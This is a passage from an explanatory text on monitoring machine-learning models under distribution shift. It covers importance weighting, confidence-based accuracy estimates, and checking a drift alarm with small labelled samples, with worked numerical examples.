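The most common assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that p(y | x) stays the same. This allows importance weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of reference input that have become more common. Suppose a vision model is 95% accurate by day and 70% accurate at night, and 80% of the labelled reference images show daytime. Its accuracy on the reference images is 90%. If half of the new images show night, the estimated accuracy falls to 82.5%. The method cannot estimate accuracy on snowy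 scenes if no reference image contains snow.

Confidence-based methods assume that the link between confidence and correctness stays the same on the new data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues consider this reasonable when a hospital changes its scanner but the task does not change. They advise against relying on it when the patient population or the meaning of the labels changes. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate with a small labelled sample.

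### Checking an alarm with labels

Labeling a small random sample can show whether accuracy has dropped sharply. If the model was 90% accurate on reference data, the operator can label 100 randomly chosen new inputs and treat 16 or more mistakes as evidence that accuracy has fallen. That many mistakes would occur only about 4% of the time if accuracy were still 90%. The test would detect a fall to 80% about 87% of the time, but a fall to 87% only about 22% of the time, so detecting small drops takes many more labels.

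The sample should include inputs that the detector did not flag. Otherwise the operator could miss a change like the new drug, which makes the model's answers wrong on familiar inputs. To check whether the alarm points to mistakes, the operator can also label some extra flagged inputs and compare the model's error rate on them with its error rate on flagged *reference* inputs, because unusual inputs may have been harder for the model all along.

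Labels can also improve the detector. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector of alignment failures in AI systems, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught. Setting the threshold with ten random labelled items per benchmark raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, while a label-free correction reached at most 0.690.

In consumer credit, where labels take a year or more to arrive, an operator can't check an alarm this way when it sounds.
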